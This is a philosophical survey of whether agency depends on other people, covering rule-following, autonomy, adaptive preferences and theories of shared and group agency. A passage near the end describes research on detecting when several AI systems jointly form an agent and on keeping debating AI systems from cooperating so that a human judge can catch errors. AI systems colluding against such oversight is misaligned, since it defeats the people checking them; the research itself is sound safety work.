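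Ayer also had a good argument that checking with other people still depends on one's own recognition. If I am unsure whether this is the plant I called by a certain name last week, I can ask a companion, but I then have to recognise the companion's words and remember what they mean. Checking has to end in something that I simply recognise. If I may rely on recognition when I listen to a companion, it is hard to see why Crusoe may not rely on it when he looks at a tree. Another person provides an extra and often better check, but it is the same kind of check.

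Several later philosophers sided with Ayer about Crusoe, though for their own reasons. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that Wittgenstein required a practice to have many occasions, not many participants, and Colin McGinn agreed. Blackburn suggested that Crusoe could interact with his past self through the signs he had left. Kloeg (2013), in *Community Rules*, tries to keep the lessons of the private language argument without concluding that an individual alone cannot follow rules. On the other side, Christopher Peacocke held that nobody can ultimately explain what it is to follow a rule without mentioning some community. John McDowell thinks that a person who follows a signpost acts on her training, and that this counts as following the signpost only because the training introduced her to a custom. This describes people who follow signposts well, but it does not rule out that Crusoe's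 long habit of marking trees could play the part that custom plays for them.

Kripke's position on Crusoe is milder than people often suppose. He allowed that we can say a physically isolated man follows rules, provided we apply our own community's tests to him. He ruled out saying this when we consider the man entirely by himself. A visitor watching from a boat could therefore say that Crusoe follows rules, even if Crusoe didn't know the visitor was there. On a stronger reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* calls the "community view", language must be actually social, not just potentially so. Only that reading would imply that the solitary builder can't have thoughts, and Ayer and Blackburn answered the arguments for it.

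She can learn from a fallen wall much as Crusoe learns from his tree. A sceptic who says she only ever wanted a wall that stands until Tuesday could say the same about any builder with a foreman and a drawing.

### Pettit on correction and conversation

In *The Common Mind* (1993), Philip Pettit described the role of other people more specifically. He started with creatures that have beliefs and desires and act on them, as many animals do. Only some of these creatures also think, by which he meant trying to get their beliefs right. To do so, a creature needs a standard that it knows it can fail to meet.

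Pettit explains in three steps how anyone acquires such a standard. A child sees a few red things and becomes inclined to put certain other things with them. Sometimes responses clash, as when a coat looks black to her in the shop but navy in the street, or black to her but navy to her friend. She then assumes that something interfered with one of the responses and looks for it, perhaps deciding that the shop was too dark. The rule she is following is the one her inclination fits when nothing interferes. She can be wrong because something may be interfering without her noticing.

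The clash can be between two people's responses or between one person's response today and her response yesterday. Pettit therefore did not claim that a solitary thinker is impossible. To argue that human thought depends on other people, he added the premise that it is "commonable", meaning that other people can find out which rules a person is following. He argued that this is possible because people give one another the authority to correct them. If a thinker answered only to her own past responses, nobody else could be sure of having grasped her rules. If Pettit is right, thoughts of the kind people actually have depend constitutively on other people. His view still allows for other kinds of thought that do not, and for creatures that act on beliefs and desires without thinking in his sense at all.

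Pettit has since moved from the content of thoughts to what people do with them. In *Made with Words*, Pettit (2008) credits Thomas Hobbes with the idea that language was an invention that transformed the mind by allowing people to reason, commit themselves and form groups. In *When Minds Converse*, Pettit (2025) argues that human minds are special because people can speak, rather than the other way round. He thinks six capacities begin as social skills in conversation, which people then apply to themselves.

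*Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, O'Madagain's (2026) review of the book, explains how this works for judgement. Imagine hunters who can make simple statements but have never asked themselves whether they have good evidence. One says the deer are in the valley, and another says they are on the mountain. To hunt together they have to settle the matter, so each must find something to support what he said. After enough of these disputes, the hunters begin to look for evidence before they speak, because they expect a challenge. Pettit tells similar stories about reasoning, questioning what one seems to see, holding values, holding one another to those values, and treating one another as persons.

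These stories avoid an old objection to theories that thought comes from language. Jerry Fodor argued that nobody could learn a word without already being able to think about what it stands for. Pettit does not have to deny this, because his hunters learn to examine beliefs they already had. But this is a serious concession for the content claim. Before they first argue about the deer, the hunters already have views about where the deer are and want to catch them, so they are already agents.

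According to the publisher's description of the book, Pettit tells the story to shed light on what these practices and skills are, not to explain how they evolved. A defender could therefore say that judgement is by nature a readiness to face a challenge, however a species acquired it. But O'Madagain reports that great apes look again when their own evidence conflicts, although they largely ignore a partner who disagrees. He also observes that a lone hunter would catch more prey if it double-checked confusing signs. Young children may come to weigh evidence through conversation, as O'Madagain thinks, while some other animals come to do so in another way. If so, conversation is a cause of weighing evidence in only some species, and not part of what weighing evidence is.

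### Wants that need a society

Some wants, such as the wish to choose one's own way of life, depend on other people more obviously than the want for deer does. In "Atomism" (1979), Charles Taylor argued against political theories, such as Robert Nozick's, that start from individual rights and treat obligations to society as something people take on only by consent. Taylor thought we say that people have rights, and stones do not, because we value certain human capacities, including the capacity to choose freely. Anyone who values a capacity has reason to want it to develop, and Taylor thought that this one develops only in a society with particular institutions and habits of discussion. He concluded that a person who insists on her right to choose also has a duty to help maintain such a society, whether or not she ever agreed to.

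Much of this is only the origin claim, which Nozick could accept and still ask why the debt is owed to society rather than just to one's parents. Taylor replies that the content of some wants also depends on culture. To want to be a self-governing individual, a person needs a certain understanding of herself, which she gets from a culture in which people debate how to live and treat some decisions as hers to make. A girl who had never come across the idea that people choose their occupation might be unhappy at the loom, but she could not want a career. This seems right about careers, but she could want to get up and stretch her legs without that idea.

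Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) describes people who lost wants of this kind as adults. Near the end of his life, Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow in what is now Montana, told a white friend about the years before his people moved onto a reservation in the 1880s. He said that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". Plenty Coups knew that many things had happened since, so Lear asks what he could have meant if he was not just describing despair.

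Lear answers with the example of the coup-stick. In battle, a Crow warrior might plant his stick in the ground to show that he would not retreat past it. After the move to the reservation, the United States government no longer allowed tribes to fight one another, and the way of life that the fighting protected had ended with the loss of the buffalo. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but nothing he did would have counted as planting a coup-stick, or even as a failed attempt to plant one. Lear compares two reasons someone might be unable to order buffalo in a restaurant. The kitchen may have run out, or there may no longer be any such thing as a restaurant. The Crow were in the second position for much of what they had lived for, so on Lear's reading, nothing that happened afterwards counted as an event in the life they had known how to live.

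The case is good evidence that some aims need a social practice. It also shows that even a brave and capable man cannot keep such an aim possible, however much he wants it. It is much weaker evidence about content, because Plenty Coups still had the concept. He could explain to his friend exactly what planting a coup-stick was, and he could wish for the old days to return, but he could not intend to plant one. The Crow still had their language and one another, so a shared language was not enough to keep the aim possible.

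The Crow were still agents. Plenty Coups farmed, told young people to get an education, and went to Washington to defend Crow land. In 1921 he laid his coup-stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, a new use for a coup-stick. Lear thinks he was acting on a hope for a good life that he did not yet have the concepts to describe. This complicates the content claim, because it suggests that a person can aim at something his culture has not given him words for. But the hope came from a boyhood dream that the tribe's elders interpreted for him, so he did not arrive at it alone. Lear is also interpreting a few remarks that another man wrote down, and he offers his reading as something Plenty Coups might have meant.

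### When a want is one's own

Other people help to form many of our wants, but that alone cannot stop those wants from being our own, since nobody chooses their upbringing. The warehouse worker, for example, wants to strike partly because her father was a union man and her friends admire people who stand up to managers. Philosophers who write about autonomy have looked for something else that distinguishes wants that are a person's own from those that are not.

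Frankfurt thought that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude to it, wherever it came from. His unwilling addict takes the drug because of a craving that he wishes did not move him, so the craving is in a sense not his own. Another addict is glad to have his craving, and it is his own. This account gives the right result for the worker if she considers her wish to strike and stands by it. But a cult can teach its recruits to want to hand over their savings and to approve of that want, and on Frankfurt's account the want would be as fully theirs as the wish to strike is hers.

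John Christman's answer was to include the want's history. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks whether a person would feel alienated from a want if she reflected on how she came to have it. Feeling alienated means rejecting the want, not just judging that it could be better. The reflection itself must not be a product of manipulation. The worker may stay just as keen on strikes after realising that her father's stories made her so, while a recruit who learned how the cult had kept him short of sleep might be horrified. For Christman, other people can play a large part in causing a want, but whether it is a person's own still depends on her reflection.

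In "Personal Autonomy and Society" (1998) and later work, Marina Oshana argues that an autonomous person must actually control her life, which requires a reasonable range of options and enough security against other people's power. One of her examples is a woman under the Taliban who used to practise medicine. After careful thought, the woman has come to believe that a life of obedience is right for her. She now needs other people's permission for almost everything, and if she changed her mind, she could not act on it. Frankfurt and Christman may have to call her autonomous. Oshana says she is not, because other people's power over her is enough to deprive her of autonomy, whatever she thinks of it.

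Oshana's account of autonomy is constitutive, in that it makes other people part of what it is to govern one's life. Even if the account is right, it does not follow that other people are part of what it is to act. The woman in the example has reasons for obeying and acts on them, so she is an agent by any ordinary standard.

Westlund's account comes closer to agency, because it concerns a person's relation to her own reasons. In "Rethinking Relational Autonomy" (2009) she considers people who defer to someone else in everything. When asked why she always puts her husband's wishes first, one wife can only say what he wishes. She does not see the question as one she should answer for herself. Another wife lives the same way, but when a friend objects, she takes the objection seriously and explains why she thinks her life is a good one. Westlund holds that only the second wife governs herself,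 because only she is ready to answer to others for how she lives. Being ready to answer does not require a person to satisfy her critics or reply to every stranger who wants an argument.

The second wife has this readiness even when she is alone in the kitchen and nobody is asking her anything, and it is not obvious why someone who had never met a critic could not have it too. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, contrasts two views of agency. On Christine Korsgaard's "inside-out" view, an agent is someone who could enter into relations of recognition if other people turned up, while for Fichte and Hegel she must already be in such relations with actual people. Westlund's readiness is a disposition, so it fits the first view at least as well as the second. The solitary builder could perhaps have it if she already asks herself whether a wider base is worth the extra stones,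 though she would lack practice and might react badly to a visitor's first objection.

### Wants that shrink to fit

The hardest cases for all these accounts are adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster named his book about them, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster accepted that someone may be wiser for deliberately giving up an impossible goal. But the fox changes his mind without noticing, and he would probably want the grapes again if they came within reach.

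Martha Nussbaum gives more serious examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly undernourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Before then, they might easily have passed Frankfurt's test. They might have passed Christman's too, since people seldom feel alienated from a contentment that everyone around them shares. Oshana can say that they lacked autonomy all along, because poverty and other people's power left them so little control.

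Many feminists dislike that conclusion. If oppression is enough to deprive people of autonomy, others have an excuse to ignore the decisions of those who most need to be heard. Christman raises this objection to constitutive accounts, and adds that they seem to turn an ideal of equal relationships into a test that devout or traditional people fail by definition. Uma Narayan, drawing on Patricia Jeffery's study *Frogs in a Well*, wrote about women in a secluded Sufi community in Delhi who wore the veil. In Narayan's account, the women found it uncomfortable and knew that seclusion limited their education, but the veil also gave them standing as respectable women, and leaving it off would have had serious consequences for them. They were making the best bargain they could with limited options. It would be a mistake to infer from their conduct that they wanted nothing else, and a worse one to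 conclude that they had no judgement of their own. Serene Khader similarly argues that people with adaptive preferences usually lack good conditions, not autonomy, and that outsiders who want to help should start by asking them what they value.

Oshana can fairly reply that saying a prisoner does not control his life neither insults him nor gives anyone permission to run what is left of it. Saying that the Taliban woman lacks autonomy may be the clearest way to describe what others have done to her. But this reply depends on treating autonomy as a condition that others can take away, like liberty, rather than as an ability to think and choose. On that understanding, an enslaved man who plans his escape lacks autonomy but has plenty of agency. This makes the objection much weaker, but it does the same to any attempt to use Oshana's account to support the claim that agency depends on the group.

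Nussbaum's example also shows that the social origin of a want tells us little about whose it is. The women learned from the people around them to accept bad water, and then learned from others, in meetings that a government had set up, to demand clean water. If the first want was not theirs because others had formed it, neither was the second. The second is more plausibly theirs because they acquired it while learning what dirty water does to their children, and they could give that as their reason if asked.

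## Theories and models that build group agency out of individuals

People who think that individuals come first can accept that the women in Andhra Pradesh got both of their wants from others. Their claim is about what groups are made of. They think that the intentions of individuals, each of whom could also plan alone, are enough to explain how people act together. If they are right about strikes, duets and walks, we need not suppose that a group contains anything further that gives its members their agency. This argument is better than an appeal to intuitions about the solitary builder, because a critic can check it piece by piece.

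### A trip to Boston

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts with one person who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan leaves a lot open, such as how to get from the airport to her house, but it already makes getting a ticket to Boston a problem to solve and rules out a ticket to Paris. It also makes certain failures irrational. Someone who never gets round to buying the ticket is incoherent about means and ends, and someone who books Paris for the same week has inconsistent plans. Reconsidering the trip every day without new information is also a failure, because plans are useful only if they are fairly stable.

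Now two people intend to go to Boston together. Bratman holds that they share this intention if they meet five conditions:

1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together, where "together" so far means no more than, say, taking the same plane.
2. Each intends that they get there partly because of the other's intention that they do.
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other along the way.
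4. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All this is largely out in the open between them.

The second condition excludes cases where each person plans to throw the other into the trunk of a car. The third excludes a pair who both intend to paint the house but do not care that one has bought green paint and the other purple. The fourth can hold because, for example, the trip is no fun alone, each needs the other's help boarding the plane, or they have exchanged promises. An earlier version from 1993, quoted in the course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, lacked the fourth condition. It required only that each person intend the joint activity, that each intend it to come about because of both intentions and through plans that fit together, and that both know all this.

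The theory is attractive because it adds so little to the psychology of a lone traveller. If I intend that we get to Boston partly through your efforts, and I know you cannot manage your luggage, then the ordinary requirement that my means fit my ends gives me a reason to help you with it. I need no separate rule of cooperation. The two travellers can even have quite different reasons for going.

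John Searle doubted that anyone could build cooperation out of ordinary intentions. He imagined business school graduates who have all read Adam Smith, and who each intend to help humanity by selfishly getting rich. Each intends to do his part and believes the others will do theirs, but they are not doing anything together. The example counts against some earlier theories, but not obviously against Bratman's, since the graduates do not care whether their plans fit together and would carry on if the others gave up.

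A harder objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to David Velleman, is that I can intend only what I think is up to me to settle. If I can settle whether we go to Boston, the decision is not really shared, and if I can't, I cannot intend that we go. Bratman answers with the fourth condition. Because your intention depends on mine, I can be fairly confident that if I keep intending the trip, you will too and we will go, though you still control your own decision. This seems right for two friends who know each other well. It is less convincing for the warehouse worker on Tuesday, who has no idea yet what thirty people will do, and Bratman explicitly sets aside the complications of larger groups.

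Bratman follows a "strategy of sufficiency", so he does not claim that people can act together only in the way he describes. He also thinks there may well be creatures that plan their own lives but cannot share intentions. If such creatures are possible, the ability to plan does not depend on the ability to act together. But Bratman's theory explains how agents make up a joint activity and takes the agents for granted. The travellers enter it with beliefs, wants and the idea of Boston already in place. A defender of the content claim could therefore accept all five conditions and still insist that neither traveller could have had a thought about Boston without a shared language.

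### Leaving without asking

Margaret Gilbert thinks that theories built on personal intentions miss something familiar to anyone who has gone for a walk with a friend. In *Walking Together* (1990), she imagines Sue Jones out alone when a man begins to walk beside her. They are clearly not walking together. Then Sue recognises him as Jack Smith, whom she would like to get to know, and Jack feels the same about her. Each now wants them to go on side by side, but each may suspect that the other would rather be alone. Gilbert then brings their wishes into the open, even having Jack and Sue announce that their goal is to go on walking in each other's company.

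Gilbert thinks Jack and Sue are still not out on a walk together. If Jack draws ahead, Sue may think him silly for defeating his own purpose, but she is not yet entitled to tell him that he must slow down. People who are walking together have that entitlement, and both know it. Gilbert argues that this entitlement is not a matter of prudence, and probably not of morality either, since Jack could know all about their goals without concluding that he had a duty to promote them.

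Sue's right to complain would come from an ordinary exchange. Jack coughs, asks if she is Sue Jones and whether she would mind if he joined her, and she says it would be nice. In Gilbert's terms, they have each put their will into a pool dedicated to one goal, and have become the "plural subject" of that goal. In an exchange of promises, each person binds himself separately, but here neither is committed until both are, and afterwards neither can cancel the commitment alone. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, still holds that each party needs the others' concurrence to leave early. On this view, Jack wrongs Sue if he turns off at the next lane without a word, even if the walk mattered very little to either of them.

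Bratman would judge Jack differently. On his view, someone who shares an intention and knowingly acts against it is, other things equal, irrational. Whether he has also wronged his partner depends on further facts, such as whether he made a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of Bratman's test cases, in which a pillager and a plunderer raid a village together. The plunderer slacks off, but it is hard to believe that he had an obligation to plunder harder. Gilbert answers that the plunderer did have an obligation, though not a moral one, and that such obligations bind even a person whose partners forced him to join.

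That last answer is hard to accept. If a gang coerces a man into a robbery, it seems perverse to say that he owes the gang his share of the work in any sense that should trouble him. Many philosophers also think that people may leave a joint activity without permission. Sue may object to Jack's silence rather than to his leaving, and she might have no complaint if he had said that his knee hurt and gone home. Critics also call Gilbert's account circular, because exchanging signs of readiness already looks like a joint activity. Still, Gilbert seems right that a partner can complain in a way that a bystander cannot, and developmental psychologists have looked for this expectation in small children.

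Gilbert denies that personal goals add up to a joint commitment, so she is not an atomist about walking together. But her account of how the commitment begins requires two people who can each offer their will to be pooled with the other's. Sue was already out walking for her own reasons before Jack turned up, so she can act without him. She does need him to gain a new standing, that of someone whose companion owes her an explanation.

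### Passing a law

In *The Ontology of Social Agency* (2008), Frederick Stoutland complains that philosophers have chosen convenient examples, such as painting a house or moving a piano. One person could do either alone, at least in principle, so it is easy to describe the group's action as the coordinated actions of its members. But nobody can pass a law, play a Mozart symphony or declare a stock dividend alone. Stoutland sees an "anti-social bias" even in philosophers who take social action seriously, because they still ascribe every intention and belief to some individual.

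Stoutland distinguishes people who come together briefly, say to hold up a board while someone nails it, from bodies such as a senate, which outlive their members and authorise some of them to speak for the whole. He thinks both kinds of group perform actions of their own. In a string quartet each musician plays a part, but all four produce the harmonies, and it makes no sense to divide these among the players. A company can also have an aim that nobody in it shares, such as a sales target its board settles on as a compromise when the managers and directors all wanted different ones.

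He also makes the more technical objection that two people cannot have intentions with the kind of common content these theories need, because an intention always includes a reference to the person who has it. Bratman has a fair reply. On his view, my intention that we travel includes my intention to do my own part and picks out who "we" are from my perspective, and your intention does the same from yours. The two intentions have to interlock, which they can do without being identical.

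The complaint about examples is harder to dismiss, because two friends with tickets to Boston are a poor model of a parliament, where rules decide whose votes count and a law can pass against the wishes of almost half the members. Yet Stoutland does not conclude that individuals depend on groups for their agency. He says his topic bears only indirectly on how individuals depend on society, and he grants that groups would have no attitudes if their members had none. He also says that some individual attitudes presuppose groups, as wanting to cash a cheque presupposes a bank. Cheques are like sonnets and careers in this respect. A senator needs a senate in order to vote, but she doesn't need one to leave the room because she is hungry, so only some of her actions depend on the group.

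### Agents larger and smaller than a person

Everyone discussed so far assumes that one human being is one agent. Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, rejects that assumption. For her, an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to rational unity, which means resolving conflicts among one's beliefs, accepting what one's attitudes imply, and ranking one's options without circularity. An agent that does these things can work out what would be best, all things considered, where "all things" covers only the thoughts that belong to one point of view. Rovane denies that the human body determines where a point of view ends.

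On this account, a newborn human is not yet an agent. Babies are moved by whatever they want at the moment. People achieve unity later, through effort, because they take up projects that require it. A career may require someone to unify most of her life, while another project may require her to unify only some of her thoughts, or some of hers with some of other people's.

Rovane's example is a philosophy department that has to design a doctoral programme. The professors could argue and then vote, but a student who asked why she had to meet some requirement would learn only how the professors had voted. A responsible department would instead collect all the relevant considerations, whoever thought of them, and work out what they jointly support. The reasons it then gives the student may not match any single professor's reasoning. Rovane thinks a department that deliberates this way is an agent,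 and that the thoughts about the programme in each professor's head belong to the department's point of view. The professor's other projects belong to an agent slightly smaller than a human being. Rovane calls this "rational fragmentation" and does not consider it irrational.

This is why Rovane denies that group agency is typically social. She defines a social relation as one between distinct agents who recognise each other as such. When one professor raises a worry about exams and another responds with a point about teaching loads, their thoughts are related in the same way as two thoughts in one person's mind, so the exchange takes place within a single agent. She allows one clear exception, Jean-Jacques Rousseau's ideal of a political community that exists only to serve the liberty and well-being of its citizens. Each citizen could pursue that community's aim as a means to her own ends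 and remain a whole agent. Rovane claims only that group agents are possible, though she suspects that some actual groups qualify.

Christine Korsgaard disagrees, arguing that a human being must be unified at any given time because she has only one body to act with. Rovane replies by citing patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. These patients soon move normally again, and they still try to coordinate their movements even when experimenters give each hemisphere separate information. Other animals also coordinate their movements. So acting with one body requires some unity, but not a commitment to weigh all one's reasons together.

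The reply works against Korsgaard's argument from the body, but it does not deal with conflicts between projects. If the meeting about the doctoral programme runs late, a professor may have to choose between staying and collecting her daughter from school. The department's point of view includes the programme but not the daughter, and on Rovane's picture the smaller agent's includes the daughter but not the programme. Yet somebody weighs one against the other and decides, and it is natural to say that the professor does, as a single human-sized agent whose concerns include the department's business. Rovane could answer that the weighing creates a new, wider point of view for the occasion. But such occasions arise every day, which makes the professor's division into separate agents look rather superficial.

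If Rovane is right, an agent of any size exists because of relations among its own thoughts, so neither human individuals nor groups automatically come first. She says that rationality requires an agent to consider others' commitments only if its own commitments require it. The solitary builder would count as an agent if she organised her life around a project of her own. Rovane remarks that most adults in "our cultural moment" take on projects covering a whole life, which suggests that a society can affect how large its agents tend to be, though only causally.

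### Three judges

Voting has another defect besides leaving students without an explanation. Suppose a court of three judges must decide whether a caterer owes damages. By law, she owes them if and only if she had a valid contract and broke it. The judges vote as follows.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did she break it? | Does she owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
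| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts that there was a contract and that the caterer broke it, and then denies what follows from those two findings. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in the 1980s. Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it as the "discursive dilemma" and used it to argue that some groups are agents.

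In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee that a group's judgements are consistent and complete if it accepts any opinions from the members as long as each member's are consistent, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, looking only at the members' opinions on that question. The case of the three judges shows why. Two of them accept that there was a contract, two accept that she broke it, and two accept that these are not both true. Since each statement has two supporters out of three, the procedure has to treat all three statements alike. If it accepts them all, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the court also contradicts itself, because it holds that there was no contract, that she did not break one, and that both things are true.

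A court that wants to be consistent therefore can't always follow the majority on all three questions. It can let the votes on the first two questions decide the third, but then the caterer has to pay although two of the three judges think she shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more striking version, in which three colleagues at the Chicago airport will take the train only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each of them thinks it fails on a different point, so all three are against taking it. But on each point, the other two think the train is good enough. If the colleagues let the majority decide each point, they will take the train even though none of them thinks they should.

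List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) argues that a group which handles its judgements in this way can have a mind of its own. The court has judgements and aims, so it can meet List's definition of an agent if it stays reasonably rational over time. It treats its earlier rulings as binding on its later ones and corrects itself when they conflict. Its past judgements are a better guide to its next ruling than the judges' personal opinions of the case. Everything the court holds still depends on what its members think and do, but no simple rule leads from their opinions on a question to the court's opinion on it.

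The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that the judges themselves may keep the court consistent. If each judge intends the court's rulings to be consistent, those intentions explain its rationality without a further mind. This assumes that if we can explain the court's behavior through its members, we don't need to explain it through the group, which List and Pettit would deny. People explain a company's actions by its strategy without doubting that its employees carry out that strategy.

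Whoever is right, the judges remain agents. The argument depends on this, because the court's view can differ from the judges' views only if the judges have views. Judge B reached hers by thinking about the evidence, and she can accept the ruling as the court's, write a dissent, or resign. Members of a group agent also don't have to share its aims. In the encyclopedia's example, a graduate student in physics has funding because the United States wants to win the space race. The student does the research but hopes to pay off a mortgage and doesn't care about the space race. List and Pettit can thus accept that group agents exist without taking any agency away from individuals, whereas Rovane's fragments seem to take some away.

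### When a causal model can treat a group as one agent

Judging whether a group is "reasonably rational" is quite subjective. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a mathematical test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with aims that none of them has separately, and want a way to tell when this has happened.

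The researchers begin with single agents. A causal model contains variables, such as what someone does and what results, and the rules that determine each variable. One of these rules might be a person's way of choosing. The researchers count such a rule as an agent, relative to some measure of success, if it responds rationally however the other rules change. In the main case, "rationally" means picking whatever gives the highest expected success in the circumstances. Any rule meets this definition if the measure of success never varies, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour would change in some circumstances.

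One test of whether a group can be described as a single agent compares a detailed model of its members with a simpler model in which the group is one agent. The test needs one translation from detailed outcomes to simple outcomes, and another from changes in the detailed model to changes in the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if two procedures give the same probabilities for the simple outcomes, for every change that the translation covers, including no change at all. The first procedure makes a change among the members and translates the outcome. The second translates the change first and applies it to the single agent. This is stricter than requiring the simple model to fit what the group has done so far, since the model also has to predict what the group would do if things were different.

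Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is a common design for learning programs, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor picks whichever action the critic scores highest, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself. But if the critic predicts well, the actor always picks the action with the highest expected reward, and they prove that a single reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the pair.

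A simulation of voting gave a less clear result. It divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which set its pollution level by a vote. Each citizen gained from her own country's pollution up to a point and lost from the world total. The researchers then altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate those changes into changes in the preferences of five imaginary persons, one for each country. They compared the resulting predictions with a baseline that ignored the changes.

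| How each country decides | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, and payments make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The errors are averages over 500 new changes, summed across the countries. The first procedure chooses the level that maximises the citizens' total benefit, and that total has the same mathematical form as one citizen's benefit. A country that uses this procedure therefore behaves exactly like one big citizen, and the small error comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting doesn't guarantee this, so its result is more informative. With a random dictator, treating the country as a person gives larger errors than ignoring the changes. The researchers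 say that they preferred simplicity to realism, and the table doesn't show that actual countries with median voters have minds.

Two agents can share a goal and still fail the test. In another example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, a payoff of 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. They want the same thing, but if both are choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so the single-agent model makes a false prediction if the pair stays at 0. The pair passes if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Some philosophers and economists would have the two ask "What is best for us?" instead of "What is best for me, given what the other does?", which also leads them to the better outcome. So whether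 two individuals amount to one agent can depend on how they reason, even when nothing else about them changes.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members' ways of choosing stay fixed whatever else changes, provided the translation keeps the different circumstances the group faces distinct. Such proofs could be useful when safety depends on AI systems not cooperating, for instance when two of them debate so that a human judge can spot errors. But the framework only describes situations in which everyone's strategy has settled, not those in which agents are still learning from one another.

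### Wholes and parts

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, calls for a more ambitious theory in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024). He observes that game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two firms or two drivers, but that no comparably good mathematics describes the relation between an agent and the agents that make it up. A satisfactory theory would describe influence in both directions. For example, a company's aims arise from its staff, and the company also shapes what its staff want.

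The causal test mainly covers the upward direction, from individuals to the group. Researchers can use it to establish that a country or a pair of programs behaves like one agent, to identify the changes under which that description would still hold, and sometimes to rule out a group agent. This is an advance on asking whether a group seems to have a mind.

The researchers' definition counts a way of choosing as an agent if it responds rationally to its circumstances, which need not include anyone else. Because the definition allows a lone agent from the start, theorems that follow from it cannot show whether the members needed the group in order to be agents. The definition may be right, but a defender of the status claim would reject it, so those theorems could not change her mind.

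The actor needs scores, but they don't have to come from another agent, so the actor and the critic are not a counterexample. The critic's scores are all the actor has to aim at, but a programmer could replace the critic with a fixed list of scores and the actor would still pick the highest. Someone who believes the content claim will say that human wants are different. The model can't be used to confirm or refute this, because it represents a want as a number attached to an outcome and leaves out how the outcome came to mean anything to anyone.

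The voting simulation has the same limitation. The researchers drew each citizen's preferences at random before any country held a vote, so the simulated countries did not shape those preferences. Real citizens grow up in existing countries and learn there what to want from a vote.

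## Evidence from children, apes and isolation

According to the origin claim, a person would never develop the capacity to act for reasons without other people. This is bolder than claiming that where a citizen grows up affects what she wants from a vote, which is clearly true. Psychologists have studied the origin claim indirectly, by watching small children and apes cooperate and by following people who had much less company than usual.

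### From acting together to controlling oneself

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead, whose students published his lectures as *Mind, Self, and Society* in 1934, thought that a person develops a self by adopting other people's attitudes towards her. A small child playing shop is the shopkeeper one moment and the customer the next. A few years later she plays baseball, and has to keep in mind at once what all the other players expect of her. Mead thought she learns from this to see her own conduct as the team would, and eventually as her whole community would.

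In the same period the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that the higher forms of thinking, such as deliberate attention, appear twice in a child's life, first between the child and other people and later within the child. In his example of pointing, a baby stretches towards a toy he can't reach, and his mother sees what he wants and fetches it. After enough repetitions, he stretches out his hand as a signal to her. Vygotsky also thought that children who talk themselves through a puzzle are taking over a job that adults used to do for them. The pointing example explains how a baby comes to ask for a toy, but not how he comes to want it, because he wanted it before his mother noticed.

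Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has spent decades comparing children with apes, suggests in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022) that early humans at some point had to forage together or starve, and that they avoided bad partners. In his account, they evolved shared intentionality, the skill and motivation to form joint goals and attend to things together, each knowing that the other is doing so too. His book *Becoming Human* (2019) draws on Vygotsky to connect this with self-control. Partners with a joint goal keep each other on task, and a child who has often been kept on task, and has done the same for others, begins to keep herself on task.

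Tomasello thinks a creature can be an agent without joint action. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he counts lizards as agents that pursue goals and apes as agents that also monitor their own decisions. He thinks acting with others gave humans a further kind of agency, in which they hold themselves to shared standards.

### Causes, ingredients and sunburn

Suppose researchers found that no child who grew up without company ever acted for a reason, and that company was the only thing these children lacked. This would establish the origin claim for human beings, but not constitutive dependence, since researchers would find the same thing if human brains simply needed company to develop.

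Counterexamples are more powerful, since a single clear one would refute a constitutive claim. But the case has to lack whatever agency is supposed to require. Davidson observed that a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a lamp could have left exactly the same mark. If thoughts are like sunburns, a castaway's thoughts may have their content partly because of people she last saw forty years ago. Her ability to think would refute the claim that agents need company at the time, but only a thinker who had never had company could refute the claim that they need to have had it at some point.

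### A partner who stops

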